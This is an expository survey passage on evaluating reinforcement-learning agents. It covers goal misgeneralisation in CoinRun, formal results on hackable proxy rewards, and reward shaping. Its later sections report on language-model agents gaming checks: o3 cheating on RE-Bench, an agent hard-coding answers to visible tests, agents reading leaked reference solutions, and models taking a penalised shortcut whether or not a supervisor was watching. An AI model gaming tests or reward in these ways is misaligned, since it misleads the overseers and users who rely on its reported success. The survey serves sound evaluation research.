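Unseen ProcGen levels come from the same generator as the training levels, but conditions may change after deployment. *VIGOR* (2026) tested agents that act on camera images with visual distractions they had not seen in training. Returns tended to fall with each increase in difficulty. On Robosuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, most of the existing methods scored close to zero under the harder distractions.

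Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated patients with diabetes. They trained eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, each on a single patient per age group and type of diabetes, then tested the policies on patients with different metabolisms. They mainly measured the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed within the recommended range, aiming for more than 80%.

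| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% |

Seven algorithms met the target on the training patient, but none did on unseen patients. The ranking of the algorithms hardly changed. Testing on the training patient therefore gave a fair idea of which algorithm was best but did not reliably show whether any was safe enough.

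Training on one patient is an extreme case, and more varied training can help a lot. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) trained a single drone-racing policy on many tracks, adjusting the choice of tracks during training. The policy then flew new tracks without further training, both in simulation and on a real drone.

### The coin at the end of the level

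An agent can also stay fully competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun.

During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the end of the level both collect it and earn the full reward of 10. Training return therefore cannot distinguish them, however many episodes or seeds the experimenter runs. Testing on unseen levels from the same generator cannot distinguish them either, because the coin is at the end of those levels too.

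Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The team made the end wall permeable to find out whether the agents were heading for it or just moving right. In all 114 episodes in which an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going.

The agent's own predictions were not useful as a warning. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were high near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. They peaked at the wall, so the critic had not learned the same wrong goal as the policy.

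The team found similar behaviour in other games:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner after the cheese had moved.
- An agent that had trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it still went out of its way to collect all of them, although half were useless.

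In all these experiments the training reward was correct, and the agents earned less of it when the environment changed. This differs from cases where an agent scores highly on an incorrect reward.

A success rate can hide the problem even when the coin has moved, by making the agent look partly successful. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected randomly placed coins in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent, run to measure how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, collected it in 55.5%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding lava and monsters. Watching the trained agent play made it clear that it wasn't seeking coins, because it ran past ones it could have collected.

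### How many telling levels it takes

The obvious remedy is to include some training levels that distinguish the two goals. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. In the maze, however, agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region where it could appear was quite large.

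*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why training may not teach the intended goal if levels that distinguish it from another goal are rare. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels, a policy that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 of average return, even if it misses all of those coins. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce this policy. If the coin is usually somewhere else after deployment, the same policy can fail almost every time. The proof establishes only that this failure is possible.

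In experiments with three small grid worlds, ordinary training needed about 10% of the levels to be telling ones in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. With the 2% from CoinRun, these figures suggest that no single percentage is safe for every task.

Averaging can also hide a wrong goal during testing. If only 1% of test levels distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one, a policy pursuing the wrong goal can score 99%, and an evaluator would probably attribute the failures to ordinary mistakes. Reporting results on those levels separately would reveal the problem, but the evaluator has to know which levels they are.

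Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for them automatically by measuring regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the policy's return there. A policy that runs past the coin has high regret on levels where the coin has moved. Their training methods keep selecting high-regret levels, so the agent practises on the levels where it does worst. In theory, if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its return is within that margin of the best return on any mix of the available levels. This requires the reward to be correct on the rare levels too.

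In practice, the methods generally needed fewer telling levels than ordinary training did, and in the maze with cheese in the corner, all of them worked when only 1% of levels were telling. The methods depend on a good estimate of the best possible return. In the game with keys and chests, one method used the highest return so far on each level as its estimate. Agents rarely did well on the telling levels by chance, so the method underestimated regret there and did worse than ordinary training.

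Well-chosen test levels can also reveal what an agent learned instead of the intended goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes per pair.

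Brown and Young used some of the pairings to give each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the other pairings, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Agents were still drawn to features of their first goal after training on a second, so two agents with the same final task could behave differently in a new maze.

Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, but the agent that chose the yellow gem had followed colour. Brown and Young used one network design and one seed per agent, so their results do not show which feature a different agent would follow.

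## When high reward comes from unintended behaviour

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. An agent can also learn exactly what its reward encourages and still not do what its designers intended, because the reward is only a proxy, which the designers can measure and use in place of the intended goal, hoping the two rise and fall together. Reward hacking becomes possible when they do not.

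An ordinary failure to learn looks different from reward hacking, because the reward is low as well:

| | Intended goal met | Intended goal not met |
|---|---|---|
| High reward | Success | Reward hacking |
| Low reward | The reward undervalues good behaviour | Ordinary failure to learn |

An evaluator who looks only at reward will notice an ordinary failure to learn but cannot tell reward hacking from success. More training often fixes a failure to learn, but it can make reward hacking worse because the agent gets better at whatever earns the reward.

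### The boat that did not finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a video game about boat racing. Most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

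In a boat-racing game, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players, so anyone who saw only a table of benchmark scores would have thought it raced very well.

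A hypothetical race shows how such a policy scores on the three measures. Suppose a boat that follows the course finishes in 100 steps and earns 120 points on the way. A boat that circles earns 30 points every 20 steps until a time limit of 200 steps, for a total of 300. Suppose also, for the average reward, that a new race starts as soon as one ends.

| Policy | Return | Average reward per step | Finishing rate |
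|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the course | 120 | 1.2 | 100% |
| Circles | 300 | 1.5 | 0% |

Circling scores higher on both return and average reward. In the finish-or-crash task, average reward corrected the ranking by return, but it can't do so here because both measures are calculated from the same points, and those points reward unintended behaviour. A shorter time limit would not help much either. With a limit of 100 steps, circling would still earn 150 points against 120.

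Only the finishing rate shows the fault, because the points don't measure whether a policy finishes. If the evaluator had defined success as scoring at least 120 points, both policies would have a success rate of 100%.

### Which proxies can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a proxy could ever mislead. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

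J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions disagree about a pair of policies when switching from one policy to the other raises one return and lowers the other. In the invented race, let J₁ be the expected points and J₂ the probability of finishing. Switching from following the course to driving in a circle raises J₁ from 120 to 300 and lowers J₂ from 1 to 0. A tie under one reward function does not count as a disagreement.

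The main example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns a reward for each one it cleans. The true reward for a room is how much the owner values having it cleaned, and the proxy reward is the value the designer programmed.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Rooms on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone, or bedroom and kitchen |
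| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom, or kitchen alone |

The first proxy leaves out the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. The second leaves out two rooms that together are worth more to the owner than the attic.

These results assume that the robot either always or never cleans a given room. If it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, the first proxy becomes hackable too. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first policy has the higher proxy return (1 versus 0.9) but the lower true return (1 versus 1.9).

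Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. They prove that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that ranks policies in the same order as the true reward is as good as the true reward, but one that gives every policy the same return is useless for choosing between them.

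The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes that action there, discounted if the return is. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its visit counts F, and each reward function is a flat slope over those points. If two slopes face different ways, some direction leads up one and down the other. When the policies can vary their probabilities freely, an agent can always take a small step in that direction, and the policies before and after the step are a hackable pair. There is no such direction only if the slopes face the same way or one of them is level.

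In the cleaning example, the coordinates are the probabilities of cleaning each room. Cleaning the attic slightly less often and the kitchen much more often lowers the proxy reward but raises the true reward.

A proxy can still mislead when only policies that do well on it are considered. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom has the highest possible proxy return, 2, and a true return of 2. One that always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 99% of the time, has a proxy return of 1.99 and a true return of 2.99. The theorem also covers nearly deterministic policies, because their probabilities can still vary a little.

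A finite set of policies leaves gaps between their visit counts, so the proxy and the true reward can have different slopes without ranking any two policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues show that there is then a useful, unhackable proxy that doesn't rank all the policies in the same order as the true reward. They prove this by gradually tilting the true reward until it is about to reverse the order of two policies, and stopping where the two tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or make them tie, so no such proxy exists.

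The finite case includes all deterministic policies in a finite environment. The theorem establishes only that a suitable proxy exists, so the one a designer has chosen may still be unsuitable. The finite case also usually excludes neural-network policies, because training can adjust their probabilities continuously.

### Hackable does not mean hacked

A hackable proxy can still lead to the best policy. If the owner values all three rooms at 1 and the proxy gives 1, 1 and 0.99, the two reward functions are hackable, yet the policy with the highest proxy return cleans all three rooms. The definition also treats the two reward functions symmetrically, so a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return can make them hackable even if no agent would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate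 change in the process.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how designers choose rewards. The definition uses a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under this policy. Reward hacking occurs if training on such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

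This definition explains why a sensible proxy can fail. Average speed is a good indicator of traffic flow when people drive normally, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But an agent that controls some of the cars can create situations that are rare in normal driving, where the correlation may no longer hold. Laidlaw and colleagues saw this in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in a language model trained on human feedback. They propose penalising a policy for visiting states and taking actions that are unusual for the base policy. In all these tests, this gave better true returns than training on the proxy alone.

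### Rewards that guide without changing the goal

Two different reward functions can rank all policies in the same order. Designers can use this to add rewards that guide learning, known as reward shaping, without changing the goal.

Careless shaping creates a new way to earn reward. Suppose a bicycle starts four steps from its goal. Each step loses 1 point, except the one that reaches the goal, which earns 100, so the direct route has a return of 97. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. Riding one step forward and one step back now earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, so without a time limit the bicycle can earn any amount by repeating these two steps and never reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a similar 1998 experiment, in which a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding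 towards the goal but not penalised for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added rewards have a discounted sum of

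[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. Every later potential cancels in the same way except the last, which leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero wherever an episode truly ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

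For the bicycle, let Φ be −3 times the distance to the goal, with no discounting. A step forward then adds 3 points and a step back subtracts 3. The direct route earns 97 + 12 = 109. A route with one step back and one extra step forward earns 95 + 12 = 107, so the detour still earns 2 points less.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward could alter the best policy in some environment, unless it only multiplies all rewards by a positive number. When γ is 1, rewards derived from a potential must sum to zero over any loop that returns to the same state. In the invented race, each lap adds 30 points, so no potential could have produced them. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward with this fault.

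The shaping rewards don't fully cancel if a time limit cuts off the episode. A bicycle that stops one step from the goal has a potential of −3, while one back at the start has −12, so shaping adds 9 points to the difference between their returns. An evaluator should therefore compare policies on the original reward, even if the shaping was harmless in training.

Potential-based shaping affects only how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, it has the same effect on learning as using the potentials as the agent's initial estimates of future reward. If the original reward is a bad proxy, the bad policy that maximises it also maximises the shaped reward.

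### Stronger agents and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early controlled study of when reward hacking appears. In four simulated environments, they defined a true reward, trained agents on nine flawed proxies, and measured both rewards. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by making the neural networks 100 to 10,000 times as large.

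| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No drop |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Sudden drop |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No drop |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Sudden drop |
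| Riverraid (Atari) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No drop |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalises shooting | No drop |
| Blood sugar | Uses health risk instead of cost | Drop, but not sudden |

One example is a highway merge, where the agent controls some of the cars and earns reward for the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars on the highway must slow from 30 to 27 metres per second to let in one more. The average speed is 27 if that car merges at the same speed, but 20 × 30/21 ≈ 28.6 if it stays stopped on the ramp, so stopping earns more reward even though the car's passengers never arrive.

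Average speed would have looked like a safe reward in a test with a small network. The true reward fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size, so extending the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted the drop. Checking that the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have predicted it either, since the correlation was positive in most cases, even for the fully trained policies.

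Pan and colleagues varied other kinds of capability, each in one environment. More precise control of the cars left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. More testing for infection, which gave the pandemic agent better information, had a similar but weaker effect. Longer training on Riverraid first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. That test used the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, with which larger networks had not lowered the true reward.

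The results depend on what the experimenters chose as the true reward. In the blood-sugar task, the true reward was the cost of treatment, and larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. The study priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so extra insulin saves money only if preventing one visit takes fewer than about 4,200 units. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the policy that counts as a failure in the study. The car stuck on the ramp is better evidence, because hardly anyone would want that result.

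### Rewards that a program has learned

A reward function learned from human judgments is also a proxy. It is fitted to judgments of only a sample of behaviour, and training then pushes the policy towards any behaviour that gets a high reward, including behaviour unlike anything in the sample.

Sometimes a learned reward is misleading because the human judgments behind it are wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object. Its human judges watched through a camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In other cases the learned reward generalises badly. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment with three Atari games in which the experimenters stopped updating the learned reward while the agent went on training. The agent eventually reached a high predicted score and a low real one.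 They also cite a language model that trained too long on a learned reward for summaries and wrote summaries that human readers judged to be worse.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a more recent example from OpenAI's chatbots. A reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures than to otherwise similar answers. Models trained with this reward model learned to mention the creatures, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train further models, which picked up the habit. A rise in average reward during training with this reward model would have included the extra points for mentioning goblins.

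### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

Language models now work as agents that write and run software, and an automatic check usually determines whether they have succeeded. Their success rate is therefore also a proxy, since it measures how often they pass the check.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, and in about 30% on another, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task it tried to cheat in every run. METR suggests that the rates differed because the model could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, but notes that those tasks may also have been harder and that the software around the model differed. The rate of cheating therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model.

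METR contrasts these agents with the one in CoastRunners, which had no general knowledge of races and could not have known what people wanted. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Asking the model to use only methods the designer probably intended did not help. MIRI quotes rates of unintended behaviour of 80% without this request and 95% with it, though with 20 runs each the difference could be chance.

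METR also points out that the model receives no reward during these tests. The tests show a habit it probably acquired in training, where similar behaviour earned reward.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far passing visible tests overstates the quality of a program. It gives agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests that check features one at a time. A hidden set checks the same features in combination. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed, so an agent that passes all the visible tests and 55% of the hidden ones has a gap of 45 points.

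Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but with the popular agent Claude Code the average gap was between 43 and 48 points. Gaps were larger on larger tasks, reaching at most 21 points where the reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points where it had more than 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and Zhao and colleagues note that some large programs divide easily into separate parts.

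Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it may reflect a lack of ability. One agent that was supposed to build a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests. Many others built features that worked separately but failed together, which could simply be the best they could do. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits a lack of ability at least as well as a habit of cheating. The gap matters to someone who needs working software whatever its cause, but the remedy may depend on the cause.

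*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unearned passes from confirmed hacking in 3,810 runs that had passed the checks of five benchmarks. A pass is unearned if the agent did not really solve the task. It counts as confirmed hacking only if the record shows a way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. For example, an agent that put correct tests in the wrong file and still passed had an unearned pass but was not hacking.

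Language models made these judgments, with a second model challenging the first. Two of the authors also labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31. The automatic judgment matched theirs on all 31, but this is little evidence of its accuracy on the eight harder runs where they disagreed.

These results are from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. A task counts as hacked if any passing run on it involved confirmed hacking.

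| Model | Tasks passed | Share with confirmed hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of the hacking involved a reference solution that the benchmark had left accessible to the agents. Hacking rates were much lower on some other benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, where GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13%.

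Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5 in this comparison, but Fable 5 was confirmed to have hacked on 12 of those 13. Fable 5.1's lower success rate may therefore reflect little or no loss of real ability.

On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 had confirmed hacking on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4, so Fable 5.1's lower pass rate does not fully explain the fall in hacking. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better training. They did not give every model the same access to the internet or to the software's past versions, so the test conditions may explain some of the change.

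Earlier evidence on whether hacking rates are changing is also mixed. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found no significant change over time. All the agents it tested hacked far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, but the benchmark had only nine ambiguous problems and 145 clear ones.

### If the reward were right

A defender of return can argue that the fault in these cases lies in the rewards, which the designers should correct, and not in the measure. The boat, the stopped car and the coding agents all did what their rewards encouraged.

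As Krakovna and colleagues note, researchers who use a game to test a learning algorithm want to know whether it can find a way to score highly. For them, circling in the lagoon is a good result that needs no correction. The reply is also right that a better reward can fix the ranking. In the invented race, a bonus of more than 180 points for finishing would give the finishing policy the higher return.

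But a designer who has not seen the circling has no reason to choose 180. With a bonus of 100, circling would have a higher return than finishing (300 to 220) but a lower average reward (1.5 to 2.2). A bonus that is large enough can also become too small when the environment changes. If someone later raised the time limit to 400 steps, circling would earn 600 points and the bonus would have to exceed 480.

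Most real goals are harder to write down than finishing a race. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot turned the block upside down. The designers would also have had to require the red block to be upright and directly above the blue one. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a self-driving car must balance arrival time, comfort, traffic law and much else, some of it hard to measure. Getting the reward nearly right does not guarantee safety, because the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to any proxy that ranks even one pair of policies differently from the true reward.

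A correct reward can also fail if the simulator is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the hackability theorem to this case. If the policies can vary freely, an imperfect model of the environment will rank some pair in the wrong order, unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same return.

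Outside a simulator, an agent may be able to influence the reward itself. A navigation app that earns reward for satisfied users could give better directions or nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

Correcting a reward after a failure may leave other ways to exploit it. Luo and colleagues report a programming task in which an early repair blocked one way for agents to see a hidden answer. The repair appeared successful because the recorded exploit no longer worked, but in one of seven new attempts, an agent read another copy of the answer that the repair had missed. After the team removed that copy, no agent reached the answer in the next attempts and one solved the task honestly. However, a few attempts cannot rule out other exploits.

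Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy and then validating that policy before deployment. Validation needs evidence other than return under the same reward, since a policy that hacks the reward will also earn a high return.

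## Checking a policy against measures outside its reward

If a reward omits something the designers care about, no total computed from that reward can reveal the omission, because policies that differ only in that respect have the same return and average reward. To find the omission, designers need information that the reward lacks, such as how often the boat in CoastRunners finished the race.

### A score the agent never sees

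*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea in a set of small test environments, each with two scoring functions. The reward function R gives the agent its rewards. The performance function R*, which the agent never observes, scores what the designers want, including safe behaviour. If the two functions are identical, a low score means that the agent coped badly with a difficulty such as a changed environment. If they differ, the agent can do well on R and badly on R*.

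Leike and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward, R, quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden performance function, R*, where it differed from R. The researchers expected this because neither algorithm can discover what the reward omits. They concede that judging an agent by a function it can't observe may seem unfair, but argue that the same situation is likely to arise in real safety-critical work.

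In one environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box stands in the way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. On a longer route, the agent pushes the box to a spot from which it can later move it back. The reward R ignores the box, so the short route earns a higher return. The separate performance measure R* subtracts 10 points if the box is in a corner.

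Suppose the short route takes 5 steps and the long one takes 7. The short route then has a return of 45 and a hidden score of 35, and the long route scores 43 on both. If training gradually shifts the policy towards the short route, the results are:

| Episodes on the short route | Mean return | Boxes stuck per 100 episodes | Mean hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| Half | 44 | 50 | 39 |
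| All | 45 | 100 | 35 |

A graph of return would show steady improvement, but an evaluator who also counted stuck boxes would see the problem. The evaluator wouldn't need to know the 10-point penalty, and would only have to decide whether a stuck box matters more than two extra steps.

R* measures more than safety. An agent that stands still until the 100-step limit harms nothing but scores −100, far below the agent that jams the box into the corner.

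### Language models in the same gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of these environments without telling them the goal or the safety rule. Each model played 100 episodes per environment.

In one environment, the agent has to water tomatoes but can also earn reward by making dry tomatoes look watered. A hidden score counts only real watering. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an open-weight model, averaged 5.01 on both, as an agent would if it earned all its reward from real watering. Someone comparing only the visible rewards would wrongly conclude that GPT-5-mini was better at the intended task.

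A gap between the two scores doesn't always change the ranking. In another environment, a shortcut crosses a tile where the agent loses visible reward only if a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always penalises crossing it. All four models preferred the shortcut, with or without the supervisor. GPT-5-mini scored 28.09 on visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. The other three also scored lower on the hidden score, but the ranking was the same on both measures. Visible reward was good enough for choosing between these models, but it overstated how well each one performed.

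Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, which widened the gap between the two scores. They explain that the models were already competent enough to find a rewarding route early, and settled on it before trying the safer one.

In all these experiments, the people who wrote R* already knew what could go wrong. For example, *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a gridworld containing an item that gives 5 points and then randomises 90% of the agent's later actions. The hidden score, R*, subtracts those 5 points. Leike and colleagues note that each performance function suits only its own environment, and that in real tasks even the designer doesn't have R*. Outside a benchmark, an evaluator can only use partial substitutes for it.

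### Measuring the outcome directly

The most direct substitute is an outcome measure that the designers leave out of the reward. Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated epidemic in a community of 1,000 people. Once a week, the policy set the dates of lockdowns and vaccination drives. They compared eight versions of two standard algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Besides reward, they measured how often the action sequences from test runs ended in the best state, with fewer than 5% of people mildly ill, fewer than 5% in hospital and fewer than 5% of households in severe financial trouble.

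These are the five algorithms with the highest mean reward when high-quality masks were plentiful. "Robust" means the version allowed for uncertainty in its actions, observations or both.

| Algorithm | Mean reward in training | Sequences ending in the best state |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, robust to both | 2.940 | 100% |
| DDPG | 2.938 | 100% |
| DDPG, robust to observations | 2.871 | 79% |
| TD3 | 2.853 | 35% |
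| DDPG, robust to both | 1.946 | 0% |

Ranking these algorithms by reward gave the right order, so this is not a case of reward hacking, but the differences in reward were a poor guide to how much the algorithms differed. Plain TD3 earned 97% as much reward as the top algorithm but reached the best state about a third as often. When good masks were scarce, the top three algorithms had mean rewards of 2.900, 2.898 and 2.894, but reached the best state in 80%, 76% and 64% of sequences.

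Gaur and colleagues then combined five measures into one ranking, and plain TD3 came first. Two of the five measure how much of the environment the algorithm explored during training, and TD3 explored far more than the two algorithms that always reached the best state. Exploration may help an algorithm learn, but a public health official choosing a finished policy would have no reason to count it. On the three measures of reward and outcome, the robust version of TD3 came first or tied for first. Outside measures help only if they track something the user wants, and combining them into one number can hide the result that matters most.

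### Splitting the reward into its parts

Many rewards are sums, and an evaluator can plot each part separately at almost no cost. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Walker, a simulated two-legged robot whose reward combines survival, forward movement and a penalty for effort. Suppose that survival earns 1 point per step and that training produces these two policies:

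| | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 400 | 1,000 |
| Forward movement | 800 | 250 |
| Effort | −100 | −50 |
| Return | 1,100 | 1,200 |

The separate parts of the return show that the later policy has a higher return because it stays upright until the time limit, even though it covers much less ground.

Splitting the reward into its parts can recover information lost in the total, but it can't reveal anything that none of the parts measures. In the box task, separating goal points from step penalties would not reveal the stuck boxes.

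### Correlation across episodes

An evaluator who records both return and a measure outside the reward can check whether the two are correlated. The correlation can mislead because episodes that fail completely strongly influence it. In the box task, suppose 20 of 100 episodes run out of time and score −100 on both measures, while 40 take the short route and 40 take the long one. The correlation between return and hidden score is 0.997 across all 100 episodes, but −1 among the 80 that reach the goal, because the route with the higher return has the lower hidden score.

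The overall correlation is high because reaching the goal is good by either measure. Once the policy always reaches the goal, it can raise its return only by changing its route, and the two measures conflict over which routes are better. This may be why Pan and colleagues found positive correlations even for policies that were exploiting their rewards. Recomputing the correlation among successful episodes, or among those with the highest returns, better indicates what further training will do.

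### Safety costs beside return

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning score harm separately from reward. At each step, the environment returns both a reward and a cost for harmful events such as touching a hazard. Tomilin and colleagues compared eight algorithms this way on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained ten policies per algorithm and task, tested each for 128 episodes, and called a result safe if the mean cost per episode was below 25.

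| Algorithm | Use of cost in training | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Highest safe return, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts its weight during training | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| P3O | Raises the penalty after violations | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |

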